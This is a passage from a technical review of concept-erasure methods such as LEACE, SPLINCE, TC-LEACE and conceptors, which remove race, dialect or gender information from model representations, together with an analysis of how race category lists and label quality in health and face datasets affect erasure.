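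FaRM kept 264 dimensions and leaked less than LEOPARD did with 15, so the number of dimensions removed is a poor guide to how much a nonlinear classifier can still learn. A linear projection can only delete directions, and it has to delete many if dialect is encoded in the shape of the data across many directions. A neural network can instead transform the space nonlinearly so that the groups overlap. Saillenfest and Lemberger acknowledge that linear projections are a limitation on this dataset.

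Leakage isn't a reliable guide to the classifier's behaviour either. LEACE reduced the accuracy of predicting dialect by only 3.5 points but closed about a third of the difference in the classifier's predictions. Deleting one dimension therefore did more for a developer who cares about the sentiment classifier's decisions than the leakage figure suggests, but very little for one who wants to publish the vectors without revealing dialect.

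### An eraser with a fixed number of dimensions

Simai and colleagues train an encoder and a decoder instead of using a projection. The encoder compresses each vector into a code of 512 numbers, and the decoder reconstructs the vector from the code and the person's label. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the code doesn't need to contain it. A second term in the training objective penalises any statistical dependence between the code and the label. The weight on this term sets the balance between hiding the label and preserving everything else. The code has 512 dimensions regardless of the weight or the number of categories.

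They tested the method on DIAL with vectors from an unmodified BERT model. The two tasks were predicting a tweet's sentiment and whether it mentions another user. They measured leakage with a four-layer neural network, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier. Always guessing that a tweet is in Standard American English would be right 63.1% of the time in the sentiment data and 50.1% in the mention data.

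| Classifier | Sentiment data: dialect, task | Mention data: dialect, task |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 64.1%, 67.2% | 52.9%, 69.1% |
| Support vector machine | 63.8%, 65.4% | 56.0%, 70.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 62.4%, 62.1% | 57.3%, 70.3% |

On the sentiment data, no classifier beat always guessing the same category by more than a point. On the mention data, the nearest-neighbour method found 4 points more leakage than the neural network did, so testing with only one kind of classifier can underestimate leakage.

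Simai and colleagues also ran a permutation test as a stricter check. They measured the dependence between codes and labels, then shuffled the labels 500 times to see how much dependence would arise by chance. They repeated this on 20 separate samples of each size. With 1,000 tweets per sample, the test never detected dialect in the codes. With 5,000, it detected dialect in 10 of the 20 sentiment samples and 13 of the 20 mention samples. It detected dialect in the original BERT vectors every time, even with 1,000 tweets. The method hides most of the signal, but an observer with enough data can still detect some of it.

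These results don't show whether the method is better than FaRM or KRaM in the earlier table, because the vectors, dialect proportions and test classifiers all differ. Simai and colleagues also report the best of five training runs, while Saillenfest and Lemberger report averages. In Simai and colleagues' own comparison on BERT vectors, sentiment accuracy was about 69% with their method, about 60% with Obliviator (an earlier nonlinear eraser) and about 67% with a version of Obliviator that also uses the sentiment labels. The difference in predictions between dialects was similarly small in all three cases.

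### Race and gender in hiring decisions

The tweet experiments erase information from a finished vector. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) instead edits large language models while they produce decisions about whether to interview job applicants. It compares Black with white candidates and women with men, using versions of the same résumé that differ only in the signals of race and gender.

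In simple tests, a prompt telling the model not to discriminate prevented measurable bias. Karvonen and Marks then added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% despite the prompts, always in favour of Black and female candidates. This happened with both open models and commercial models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet.

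The researchers tested the edit on open models from Google's Gemma family and the company Mistral, because it requires access to a model's internal vectors. At each layer, they averaged the vectors for the two racial groups over a separate set of synthetic texts, took the difference and divided each coordinate by its standard deviation. This gave them a direction for race, and they found one for gender the same way. While the model read a résumé, they set each vector's position along these directions to the midpoint between the two groups.

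The edit removes one dimension per attribute from each layer, as LEACE would for a two-valued label, but it doesn't guarantee linear guardedness. Dividing by the standard deviations turns the removed direction away from the line between the two means, so the means can still differ somewhat after the edit. Karvonen and Marks judged the edit by the hiring decisions, not by whether a classifier could still detect race.

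The edit worked well by that standard. The differences in interview rates usually fell below 1% and always below 2.5%, and average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8%. The edit also reduced bias when the only clue to race was a college affiliation, such as the historically Black Morehouse College rather than Emory University. The synthetic texts used to find the race direction came from a separate dataset, so the direction seems to apply beyond their wording.

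On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, Gemma-2 and Mistral lost less than 0.5%, while the Gemma-3 models lost between 1% and 3.7%. Setting the race and gender components to zero instead of the midpoint did far more harm and could leave Gemma-3 unable to give a valid answer. Two directions are a tiny share of the thousands in each layer, and deleting 17 random ones per layer hardly affected the larger models in *LEACE*. The loss in Gemma-3 therefore probably depends more on what those directions contain than on their number. Because the edit also covered gender, these results don't show how much performance would be lost by erasing race alone.

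### What short lists can show about longer ones

With a linear eraser and a refitted linear task classifier, erasing a longer list of groups loses at least as much task performance as erasing only two groups from that list, because it removes the direction between those two and usually other directions too. On DIAL, LEACE's two-group erasure lowered sentiment accuracy by 0.1 points, which suggests that this minimum loss is close to zero. The additional loss from removing more directions could be anywhere from zero to large.

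Two-group experiments reveal even less about the groups they leave out. In the earlier example, the white mean is (0, 0, 0), the Black mean is (2, 0, 0) and the Asian mean is (0, 2, 0). If a hiring model scores candidates by adding the first two coordinates, white candidates average 0, while Black and Asian candidates both average 2. An eraser fitted only to Black and white candidates deletes the first coordinate, which lowers the Black average to 0 and leaves the Asian average at 2. This closes the gap between Black and white candidates but creates one between Black and Asian candidates. A test that compares only Black and white candidates would not detect the new gap.

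At least three groups are needed to test whether deleting one direction is enough to make all the means nearly equal. An experiment could settle this by deleting one direction, then two, and measuring leakage separately for each group. If deleting the second direction made little difference, that would be some evidence, from those three groups only, that longer lists of categories add fewer dimensions than the maximum.

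Longer lists of categories pose a different problem for nonlinear erasers, which don't follow the *k* − 1 rule. LEOPARD compares every pair of groups, so two groups need one comparison and nineteen need 171. On DIAL, it estimated the difference between dialects from batches of 2,048 tweets. A group that made up 0.1% of the data would have about two members in each batch, and the estimate is undefined for a group with only one. Simai and colleagues used batches of 16,384, in which such a group would still have only about 16 members. Their one erasure test with more than two categories used simulated data divided into four equally large groups, so it included no rare groups.

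## Tests of erasers designed to lose less task information

LEACE computes its edit without using information about the task the vectors will be used for. A developer who knows the task can use task labels to protect the information relevant to it, and one who can tolerate incomplete erasure can delete fewer directions or only shrink them.

### Preserving the covariance with the task

SPLINCE, the eraser from *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, adds a requirement to linear guardedness. Let *b* be the list of covariances between each coordinate of the vector and the task label. The projection *P* must still satisfy *PC* = 0, which makes the class means equal, but it must also satisfy *Pb* = *b*, so that every coordinate keeps its covariance with the task. In whitened coordinates, the method works as follows:

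1. Send every direction in the race subspace to zero, as LEACE does.
2. Leave the task vector *t* where it is.
3. Leave every direction at right angles to both unchanged.

These rules determine the whole projection, and no other affine eraser that meets both requirements moves the vectors less.

In the earlier example, the two coordinates were the task label *Y* and the race label *Z*, which agreed for 80% of people. Their covariances with *Y* are 1 and 0.6. LEACE turns the vector into (*Y* − 0.6*Z*, 0), which lowers these covariances to 0.64 and 0. SPLINCE turns it into (1.56(*Y* − 0.6*Z*), 0.94(*Y* − 0.6*Z*)), which keeps them at 1 and 0.6.

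Both edited vectors contain only *Y* − 0.6*Z*, at different scales. An unpenalised regression refitted on either one therefore has an R² of 0.64, as the refitting theorem implies. A penalty on large weights raises the error less after SPLINCE, because its larger coordinates need smaller weights. With the penalty used earlier (0.5 times the sum of the squared weights), the mean squared error is 0.48 after LEACE and 0.38 after SPLINCE.

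Either LEACE or SPLINCE can do better when the model applied after erasure is frozen. A frozen classifier that uses only the second coordinate gives everyone a score of zero after LEACE, but gives everyone a score with the right sign after SPLINCE. A frozen regression that uses only the first coordinate has an error of 0.36 after LEACE and 0.56 after SPLINCE, because SPLINCE amplifies the scores and makes them too large.

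*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* reports that SPLINCE outperforms earlier erasers on web biographies and on WinoBias, which tests whether models match pronouns to occupations by gender stereotype. The refitting theorem implies that SPLINCE's advantage over LEACE must come mainly from classifiers that are frozen or regularised. He and colleagues compared the two erasers on chest X-rays, using retrained linear classifiers. AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one (0.5 is chance), never differed by more than 0.009 between the two.

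### When the race subspace contains the task direction

SPLINCE can't preserve the task covariance if *b* lies in the span of *C*'s columns, because any projection that sends those columns to zero also sends *b* to zero. No linear classifier can then predict the task better than a constant guess. With two race categories, this happens only if *b* is parallel to the difference between the two means. Each extra category can add a direction to the span, so *b* can lie in it in more cases.

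In the three-group example, a longer list of categories can make SPLINCE impossible. Suppose the representation's covariances with the task are (1, −1, 0). The white/non-white eraser deletes only the direction (1, 1, 0), so SPLINCE can preserve these covariances. The three-way eraser deletes the whole plane of the first two coordinates, which contains (1, −1, 0), so no linear three-way eraser can preserve them.

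In 768 dimensions, an exact overlap with nineteen categories would be a coincidence, but a partial overlap is normal and makes SPLINCE move the vectors further. In whitened coordinates, the extra mean squared change is

‖Π*t*‖² / (‖*t*‖² − ‖Π*t*‖²)

This is the explained variance that erasure removes, divided by what remains. In the earlier seven-category example, LEACE removed 0.065 of an R² of 0.50, so the extra change is 0.15 units, compared with the 6 that LEACE removes. If the race subspace contained 99% of the squared length of *t*, the extra change would be 99 units. SPLINCE would then amplify the small part of the task signal that remained by a factor of 100, along with any error in estimating it.

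Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure this kind of overlap by erasing one concept with LEACE and recording the fraction by which a second concept becomes harder to predict. For least-squares prediction, that fraction is ‖Π*t*‖² / ‖*t*‖², or 13% in the seven-category example. To reduce the overlap, they then train a transformation of the vectors and apply an existing eraser to the result.

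On average, this raised accuracy in the worst-off group by 21.89 points at similar leakage. Rearranging the same linear information cannot explain all of the gain. If the transformation were linear and reversible, erasure would lose the same information and a classifier refitted without a penalty would do equally well with or without it.

### Equal averages overall or within each diagnosis

LEACE and SPLINCE both equalize the groups' average scores over the whole population. He et al. prove that this conflicts with equalizing them among people with the same task label. Suppose groups A and B have 100 patients each, with 80 ill in group A and 20 in group B. A diagnostic score averages 1 for ill patients and 0 for well patients in both groups, so its overall average is 0.8 in group A and 0.2 in group B.

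| Average score | Group A (80 ill, 20 well) | Group B (20 ill, 80 well) |
|---|---|---|
| Before: ill patients | 1 | 1 |
| Before: well patients | 0 | 0 |
| Before: whole group | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| After: ill patients | 0.4 | 1 |
| After: well patients | −0.6 | 0 |
| After: whole group | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Before the edit, a patient's score doesn't help predict their group once the diagnosis is known, but the group averages differ by 0.6 because the illness rates differ. Subtracting 0.6 from every score in group A makes the averages equal, but it also creates a gap of 0.6 between the groups among both ill and well patients.

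In general, if a score has the same average in both groups for each diagnosis, the group averages differ by

β × (average score of ill patients − average score of well patients)

where β is the difference between the groups' illness rates. This is zero only if the illness rates are equal or the score fails to separate ill patients from well ones. A similar result holds for nonlinear erasers that make the entire vector independent of the group. If the vector still contains information about the diagnosis and β isn't zero, it must reveal something about the group among patients with the same diagnosis.

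The edit in the table makes ill patients in group A harder to tell from well patients in group B, because the gap between their average scores shrinks from 1 to 0.4. The gap between ill patients in group B and well patients in group A grows to 1.6, but there are far fewer such pairs. If scores are normally distributed within each cell with a standard deviation of 0.5, the AUROC for the diagnosis falls from 0.92 to 0.79.

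He and colleagues derived a formula for this loss that a developer can apply before erasing anything. Across 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, the formula explained 92% to 96% of the variation in this part of the loss for linear classifiers.

### Task-conditional LEACE

Task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), developed by He and colleagues, equalizes the groups' average vectors within each task class instead of over the whole population. For two groups and two classes, it computes the covariance between the vector and the group label separately among ill and well patients, then deletes both resulting directions using the LEACE formula. Fitting the eraser requires each person's group and task labels, but applying it to new people requires neither.

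After this edit, the two groups' average vectors still differ if their illness rates differ, and a linear classifier can use that difference to guess someone's group. But among people with the same diagnosis, every linear score has the same average in both groups, at least on the data used to fit the edit.

The 85 attribute pairs came from CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities with yes-or-no labels such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones". In each pair, He and colleagues erased one attribute and used the other as the task. They used four frozen encoders and trained new classifiers on the vectors after erasure.

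LEACE made the linear classifier worse at ranking people from different groups against each other, but this lowered its AUROC by only 0.011 to 0.014. TC-LEACE reduced that loss to between 0.004 and 0.007. The benefit came almost entirely from the third of attribute pairs with the strongest association, where TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of the loss. In the third with the weakest association, it did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it deletes up to two directions instead of one. The average benefit over all 85 attribute pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

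Nonlinear classifiers could still predict the erased attribute after either eraser was applied. Among people with the same task label, their AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.90 after LEACE and at most 0.009 lower after TC-LEACE.

The task and the attribute were much more strongly associated in the chest X-ray test. He and colleagues used 19,237 images from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the attribute to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. About 88% of images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. The table gives AUROC for an encoder trained on chest X-rays. The last two rows show how well a classifier given the diagnosis can detect a tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

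| Classifier | Original vectors | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, MLP | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube within diagnosis, linear | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube within diagnosis, linear or MLP | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE deleted one dimension out of 768 and lowered the linear classifier's performance by 0.176. TC-LEACE deleted up to two and lowered it by only 0.042, so the number of dimensions removed poorly predicts the loss here. Some of the performance lost with LEACE had come from a shortcut, since the tube is a clue to the diagnosis. But TC-LEACE also performed better when He and colleagues compared only images without a tube (0.854 versus 0.808).

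The last row shows that the LEACE-erased vectors can still be used to detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. A common privacy check would have missed this leakage, because a classifier that used only the erased vectors reached an AUROC of 0.804, lower than the 0.886 possible from the diagnosis alone.

He and colleagues also tested a method that subtracts the average difference between images with and without a tube, using each image's label, much as oracle LEACE does. Across three encoders, the MLP's AUROC for detecting the tube among patients with the same diagnosis was 0.066 to 0.142 higher than on the original vectors. The average difference is partly due to pneumothorax, and the method subtracts that part too from every image with a tube, which leaves a new trace of the tube within each diagnosis.

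The proofs and tests all use a binary task and a binary attribute, and none of the attributes is race. He and colleagues suggest that erasing race from medical vectors would also suppress real differences in disease rates between racial groups. TC-LEACE would preserve those differences, but it would also preserve errors in the diagnoses. If doctors underdiagnose a disease in one racial group, for example, the method would preserve the lower recorded rate as task information.

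### Many groups and many diagnoses

He and colleagues' method extends to longer lists of categories. This extension is a calculation that they did not test. Within one task class, making the means of *k* groups equal requires deleting up to *k* − 1 directions. With *m* task classes, the eraser can therefore delete up to

*m*(*k* − 1)

dimensions, as long as the representation has that many. For two groups and two classes, this gives the two directions of TC-LEACE.

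A developer working with fourteen diagnoses could fit a separate eraser for each one, but would then have to store fourteen versions of every vector. A single eraser for all fourteen would have to equalize the group means among patients with each diagnosis and among patients without it, which makes 28 sets of means.

| Race categories | LEACE | Task-conditional, one diagnosis | Task-conditional, fourteen diagnoses |
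|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 28 |
| 7 | 6 | 12 | 168 |
| 19 | 18 | 36 | 504 |

For nineteen categories, a single eraser could delete up to 504 of 768 dimensions. If the differences between racial groups are the same for ill and well patients, the two sets of differences span the same *k* − 1 directions, and conditioning on the diagnosis adds none. As before, though, sampling noise would make the fitted eraser delete close to the maximum number of dimensions.

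Dividing the groups by diagnosis also makes them smaller. If 2% of a group of 5,000 people have a disease, the eraser estimates the mean for ill members from 100 people. In 768 whitened dimensions, the squared error of that mean is about 7.7, compared with 0.15 for the mean of the whole group.

This problem affected the X-ray test even with two groups. Only 170 of its 19,237 images showed a tube without a pneumothorax, and He and colleagues fitted TC-LEACE on about 100 of them. Among images without a pneumothorax, a linear classifier detected tubes better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE (0.651 versus 0.608). When they fitted and tested the erasers on the same vectors, the classifier performed at about chance within both diagnoses after TC-LEACE, so its weaker erasure on new images came from the small sample.

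### Deleting only the strongest directions

A developer can also accept class means that still differ slightly. SAL, from *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (2022), applies a singular value decomposition to the cross-covariance matrix *C*. This finds the directions in which the vectors vary with the label and ranks them from strongest to weakest by their singular values. Deleting every direction with a nonzero singular value makes the class means equal. The truncated version stops deleting directions once the largest singular value is more than α times the next one, where α is a threshold the user chooses.

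For race, this ordering puts small groups at a disadvantage. The column of *C* for a category is pⱼ(μⱼ − μ), so a group's share of the population counts as much as its distance from the overall mean. In the three-group example, the Black and Asian means are both 2 units from the white mean. If 90% of people are white, 9% Black and 1% Asian, the singular values are 0.231 and 0.024, a ratio of 9.5.

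With a threshold of 5, truncated SAL deletes one direction. The distance between the Black and white means falls from 2 to about 0.1, but the Asian mean stays almost exactly 2 units from the white mean. If the three groups were equally large, the ratio would be only 1.7 and the same threshold would delete both directions. Whether truncation protects the Asian group therefore depends on the group's size, even though its representation is the same in both cases.

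A developer could give every group equal weight by dividing each column of *C* by that group's share. But this magnifies the sampling noise in small groups, so a group of 50 people could produce the largest singular value by chance.

The protection a small group loses through truncation depends on how much the full eraser would have provided. For the earlier group of 50 people, the full eraser would have removed only 6% of the squared gap at a distance of one unit but 62% at five units, so truncation removes much more protection when the group is further away.

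The possible gain in task performance is usually small too. Keeping one direction instead of deleting it saves on average 1/768 of a refitted regression's explained variance, if the direction is unrelated to the task. SAL ranks directions only by their covariance with race, so it may delete the directions most useful for the task and keep useless ones.

### Shrinking directions instead of deleting them

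A conceptor is a matrix that captures the directions in which a chosen set of vectors varies most. Debiasing applies its negation, *I* − *C*̃, where *C*̃ is the conceptor. This multiplies a principal direction with variance σ² by

1 / (1 + α²σ²)

Here α controls the strength of the edit. With α = 2, a direction with a variance of 1 shrinks to 20% of its length, while one with a variance of 0.01 keeps 96%. As *Thy algorithm shalt not bear false witness* (2020) explains, the edit therefore changes some components of some vectors and leaves others almost unchanged.

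Karve, Ungar and Sedoc (2019), in *Conceptor Debiasing of Word Representations Evaluated on WEAT*, used conceptors to reduce racial and gender bias together in ordinary word vectors and vectors from language models. Conceptors can be combined with operations that resemble the logical "and", "or" and "not", so a developer can build one for race and one for gender, then combine them. *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models* (2022) proposes using these operations for intersectional bias and attributes Karve and colleagues' weak results on BERT to a poor choice of the words that define the bias.

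WEAT compares two groups at a time, so a good score doesn't show that a conceptor works for many categories. In Popović and colleagues' comparison, conceptors left more racial bias than HardWEAT did, even on WEAT, though they preserved word similarity better.

A negated conceptor with a finite α shrinks directions but removes no dimensions, because it never multiplies a direction by zero. A linear classifier can undo the shrinking by using larger weights. If a classifier is retrained without a penalty on large weights, it can predict both race and the task exactly as well as before. The edit can help only where scale matters, such as in similarity searches, frozen classifiers and classifiers trained with that penalty.

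Conceptors also shrink the directions of small groups least, because those directions usually have less variance. In the example with 90%, 9% and 1% of people, a conceptor with α = 2 could be fitted to the centred group means, weighted by group size. The distance from the white mean would then fall from 2 to about 0.9 for the Black mean, but only to about 1.7 for the Asian mean. Fitting the conceptor to equal numbers of people or words from each group would shrink the two distances equally, but the new classifier could still recover all three categories.

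## Surveys and audits of coarse and fine race categories

Developers usually use the race categories that came with their data instead of drawing up their own. The number of dimensions an eraser removes therefore often depends on categories that a statistics office or software supplier chose years earlier.

### The lists that come with the data

Most US health records follow a 1997 standard from the Office of Management and Budget, a White House agency. *Issues With Variability in Electronic Health Record Data About Race and Ethnicity* (Cook, Espinoza and colleagues, 2022) lists the standard's five races: American Indian or Alaska Native, Asian, Black or African American, Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander, and White. A separate question asks whether the person is Hispanic or Latino. The agency revised the standard in 2024, merging the two questions into one and adding "Middle Eastern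 or North African", which makes seven categories. The revision gave federal agencies five years to switch, so current data can follow either list.

In England, the number of ethnic categories in a health record depends on which census its list is based on. *Understanding the quality of ethnicity data recorded in health-related administrative data sources* (Razieh, Powell and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2021 census has 19 categories, but general practices still use 18, based on the 2011 census, and hospitals use 16, based on the 2001 census. Each list also has a short version with five broad groups: White, Asian, Black, Mixed and Other.

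| List | Categories | Most dimensions LEACE removes |
|---|---|---|
| RFW faces | 4 | 3 |
| US standard of 1997, race only | 5 | 4 |
| English health records, broad groups | 5 | 4 |
| US standard of 2024 | 7 | 6 |
| FairFace faces | 7 | 6 |
| English hospital records | 16 | 15 |
| English general practice records | 18 | 17 |
| Census 2021, England and Wales | 19 | 18 |

FairFace, a face dataset, uses seven groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. The limits in the table assume one category per person. Both US standards let people tick several races, and if each box is treated as a separate label, the limits rise to five and seven dimensions. Combining the five races in the 1997 standard with the Hispanic question gives ten categories and a limit of nine dimensions.

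US health-record software also has a much longer list, which divides the five races into almost 900 subcategories. If every subcategory had at least one patient, an eraser fitted to the full list could reduce a 768-dimensional representation to a constant.

### Which changes are refinements

An eraser fitted to a new list of race categories is guaranteed to erase the categories of an old list only if each new category fits entirely within an old one. Splitting "Middle Eastern or North African" from "White" meets this condition on paper, because the 1997 definition of White includes people with origins in the Middle East and North Africa. The split adds at most one dimension to those the eraser removes. In practice, the guarantee fails if someone who used to tick "Black" or "Asian" chooses the new box, as may happen.

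Under the 1997 standard, a Hispanic person also has a race, but the 2024 standard lists "Hispanic or Latino" alongside the races and lets them tick it alone. People who used to count as White, Black or another race then share one category, so the new list is not a refinement of the old one, and equal means on the new list don't guarantee equal means on the old one. Researchers were already merging race and ethnicity before the revision. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (2019), for example, counted every Stanford hospital patient with Hispanic ethnicity as Hispanic, whatever their recorded race.

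In England, the 2011 census moved "Chinese" from the broad group "Other" to "Asian", but the health records that Razieh and colleagues studied still have it under "Other". Because the two five-group lists group people differently, an eraser fitted to one can leave the other recoverable from the representation. An eraser fitted to the detailed health-record categories removes both, because each five-group list is a different merging of those categories.

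Venkataramani, Manski and Mullahy (2025) point out in *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification* that a research study and a clinic may both use "White" and "Nonwhite" but put the same person in different categories. They suggest a bridging period after any change to a category list, in which people answer both the old question and the new one. A developer could also use these answers to fit an eraser to one list and measure leakage on the other.

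### What broad groups hide

Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, analysed 418,000 emergency visits by 201,000 patients at a Boston hospital. Patients could give a broad label, such as "Asian", or a specific one, such as "Asian - Chinese". This produced four broad groups and, within them, 26 detailed ones, counting the patients who gave only a broad label as a detailed group of their own.

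The study tested how well five risk scores predict three outcomes: admission to hospital, intensive care or death within 12 hours, and a return visit within 72 hours. Two were already in clinical use, and three were logistic regressions trained on the hospital's data. For the regressions, Movva and colleagues compared the spread in performance across the four broad groups with the average spread across the detailed groups within each broad group.

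The spread within the broad groups was larger than the spread between them for 9 of the 12 combinations of outcome and performance measure, and in some cases more than twice as large. Noisier estimates for small groups could produce this pattern on their own, but it held when the researchers reduced the broad groups to the average size of the detailed ones.

Movva and colleagues compared patients' diagnoses but did not test an eraser. Indian patients had higher rates of hypothyroidism than other Asian patients, Chinese patients had higher rates of kidney failure, and Korean patients had higher rates of alcohol abuse. If a patient's vector has a 1 for each diagnosis the patient has and a 0 for every other, a group's class mean is its list of diagnosis rates. The class means of these groups therefore differ, and an eraser fitted to the four broad groups doesn't have to remove the differences.

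Making the "Asian" and "White" means equal constrains only the average over everyone in each group. A small subgroup can still be far from that average because it contributes little to it. The hospital had 4,027 Chinese patients and 859 Indian patients. Suppose that after erasure a linear score averages 0 for Asian patients as a whole, and also for those who are neither Chinese nor Indian. If Chinese patients average 0.1, Indian patients must average −0.47.

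Fitting the eraser to all 26 groups would remove these differences in means, but not every gap in performance. Movva and colleagues also found that the same symptoms and measurements predict admission differently across detailed groups, and equalizing the means would not change that. They studied one hospital and expect the pattern to vary between hospitals and regions.

### How far the labels can be trusted

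Even broad race labels can be inconsistent across datasets. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) compared the face datasets FairFace, RFW, BFW and LAOFIW on the four categories they share: Black, White, Asian and South Asian. They trained one classifier on each dataset to learn how its annotators assign race, then had all four classifiers label the same faces. The RFW classifier matched the labels of 93% of new RFW faces, but only 81% on average in the other datasets. For the BFW classifier, the figures were 90% and 72%.

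Differences between the datasets' photographs could explain some of this drop. To check, Khan and Fu split each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. In three of the four datasets, these classifiers agreed with one another more than classifiers from different datasets did, even though their training sets contained far fewer faces. This suggests that the datasets differ in their rules for assigning race.

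Khan and Fu also collected photographs of eight ethnic groups, two from each region that the categories are meant to cover. The table shows the four classifiers' agreement beyond chance, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement). The second column gives the average for the faces labelled as each category in the datasets.

| Category | Agreement in the datasets | Ethnic group with more agreement | Ethnic group with less agreement |
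|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.78 | Gambian, 0.89 | Ethiopian, 0.58 |
| Asian | 0.73 | Korean, 0.96 | Filipino, 0.47 |
| South Asian | 0.65 | Bengali, 0.70 | Balochi, 0.35 |
| White | 0.62 | Icelandic, 0.94 | Sardinian, 0.49 |

Khan and Fu conclude that the categories partly encode stereotypes, and that the datasets agree on who is Black because they contain a narrow range of Black faces. Each ethnic group had only 27 to 49 photographs, so the exact values are uncertain, but the gaps within each region are large.

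An eraser can still work when some labels are wrong, provided that the errors are random. Suppose two equally large groups have means of 0 and 2 along some direction, and random errors swap 10% of the labels. The labelled groups then have means of 0.2 and 1.8. The gap is smaller but has the same direction, so LEACE deletes the same dimension and makes the true means equal as well.

In the face datasets with several photographs per person, the classifiers disagreed repeatedly about the same individuals, so the disagreements between datasets are not random. These individuals' appearance affects both the label and the vector, so the difference between the means of the labelled groups can point in a different direction from the difference between self-identified groups.

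Detailed labels are less reliable than broad ones. Razieh and colleagues linked the records of up to 47.8 million people in four English health datasets to their answers in the 2021 census. Agreement ranged from 86.4% to 92.4% on the detailed categories and from 93.3% to 96.4% on the five broad groups. These averages mostly reflect the White British majority, for whom agreement was at least 96%. Agreement was at least 93% for Bangladeshi people but no more than 19% for "Other Black".

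At most 6% of the people whom health records list as Gypsy or Irish Traveller gave that answer in the census. An eraser fitted to the health-record labels would therefore estimate this group's mean almost entirely from other people. Suppose the errors are random, the other 94% have the same mean as the majority, and the group's true mean is one unit from the majority's in 768 whitened dimensions. The gap between the labelled group's mean and the majority's is then only 0.06 units. To reduce the squared error in the estimated mean to the size of the squared gap, the developer would need about 213,000 people with this label, more than chose the category in the whole census.

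Detailed labels are also scarce. In the Boston data, 92% of visits by White patients and 83% of visits by Black patients have only the broad label. Cook and colleagues examined a national COVID-19 database with records of 6.5 million patients from 56 health institutions. After the database's staff converted the records to a common format, only 2,477 patients still had a detailed race code such as "Filipino". Another 546 had a detailed code in the original records, but the conversion merged it into "Asian".

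The 56 institutions used ten combinations of race categories. Data from 41 institutions followed the 1997 standard, leaving aside American Indian and Alaska Native patients, whose records the database had masked. Five institutions had extra categories, and ten lacked at least one standard category. White was the only category that all 56 institutions had.

The converted database had 25 race values, so an eraser fitted to them without merging any could delete up to 24 dimensions. Many of these dimensions would have little to do with race. The values include "Unknown", "Null", "No information" and "No matching concept", and "Black" (18,885 patients) is separate from "Black or African American". The difference between the mean representations of patients in those last two groups probably reflects which institutions used which code.

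### "Other", multiracial and missing labels

In the same database, 20.7% of all patients and 51.7% of Hispanic patients had no standard race category. Discarding these patients before fitting the eraser would therefore exclude Hispanic patients disproportionately.

Keeping "Other" as a category doesn't solve the problem. Of the patients whom institutions had labelled "Other", 61% were Hispanic. The database also used "Other" for all American Indian and Alaska Native patients while the US National Institutes of Health consulted tribal leaders about the use of their data. An eraser fitted to this category equalizes the average of a mixed group whose proportions depend on administrative rules.

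Multiracial patients made up 1.5% of the database, and institutions used 119 different codes for them. Only 3.8% of these patients had more than one specific race on record, in 101 combinations. For the rest, the label doesn't specify which races they identify with. *Describing characteristics and treatment patterns of patients hospitalized with COVID-19* used records that allowed only one race per patient, so multiracial people may appear under just one of their races or under "Other/Unknown". In that study, "Other" could not be distinguished from a missing answer.

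Missing race labels can be related to illness as well as to race. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, the small group of patients of unknown race had an elevated death rate. An eraser with an "Unknown" column, like the one Askari and Golnari fitted to chest X-rays, could therefore delete a direction that helps to predict death. Fitting the eraser without these patients avoids this problem, but then it does not constrain their average representation.

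Some studies keep only two racial groups. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) tried to predict race from nurses' notes at two hospitals after deleting explicit mentions of it. They used only Black and White patients because the other groups were small. Their best models had an AUROC of 0.83 at the first hospital and 0.78 at the second. An earlier study of notes from the first hospital reached only 0.62, which Adam and colleagues attribute to its pooling of all non-White patients.

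The two studies also differed in other ways, so pooling may not explain the whole gap. But the gap fits the theory, since the pooled groups' differences from the majority can partly cancel. A low score for white/non-white is therefore weak evidence that a representation contains little information about race. Dropping the smaller groups gives a clearer result for the two that remain, but leaves the dropped groups unmeasured.

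### Short lists, long lists and lists made for the purpose

The main argument for using fewer categories is reliability. Broad labels match people's own answers more often, and larger groups give more accurate estimates of their means. If the Boston patients had 768-dimensional vectors, the earlier formula implies that an eraser would remove about 94% of a squared gap of one unit for the 11,000 Asian patients as one group, but only 39% for the 500 Korean patients.

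A short list also removes fewer dimensions, but this is a weaker argument for using one. Going from five categories to nineteen removes 14 more dimensions out of 768, and deleting 14 at random hardly affects most tasks. The more serious problem with short lists is that they close only the gaps between the averages of broad groups, and the differences within those groups may be just as large.

A long list of race and ethnicity categories includes small groups by name. Erasing those categories also erases any shorter list made by merging them, and this still works if the mix of people within a broad group changes. But listing a group separately doesn't guarantee that erasure works well for it. For the 250 Cuban patients in the Boston data, the eraser would remove only about 25% of a squared gap of one unit.

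More detailed data would help, and Movva and colleagues urge hospitals to collect it. But the data could also be used for racial targeting, according to a warning in Fierce Healthcare's *Why more granular racial, ethnic data could improve maternal outcomes*, an article about research that found large differences in low birth weight within broad US racial and ethnic groups.

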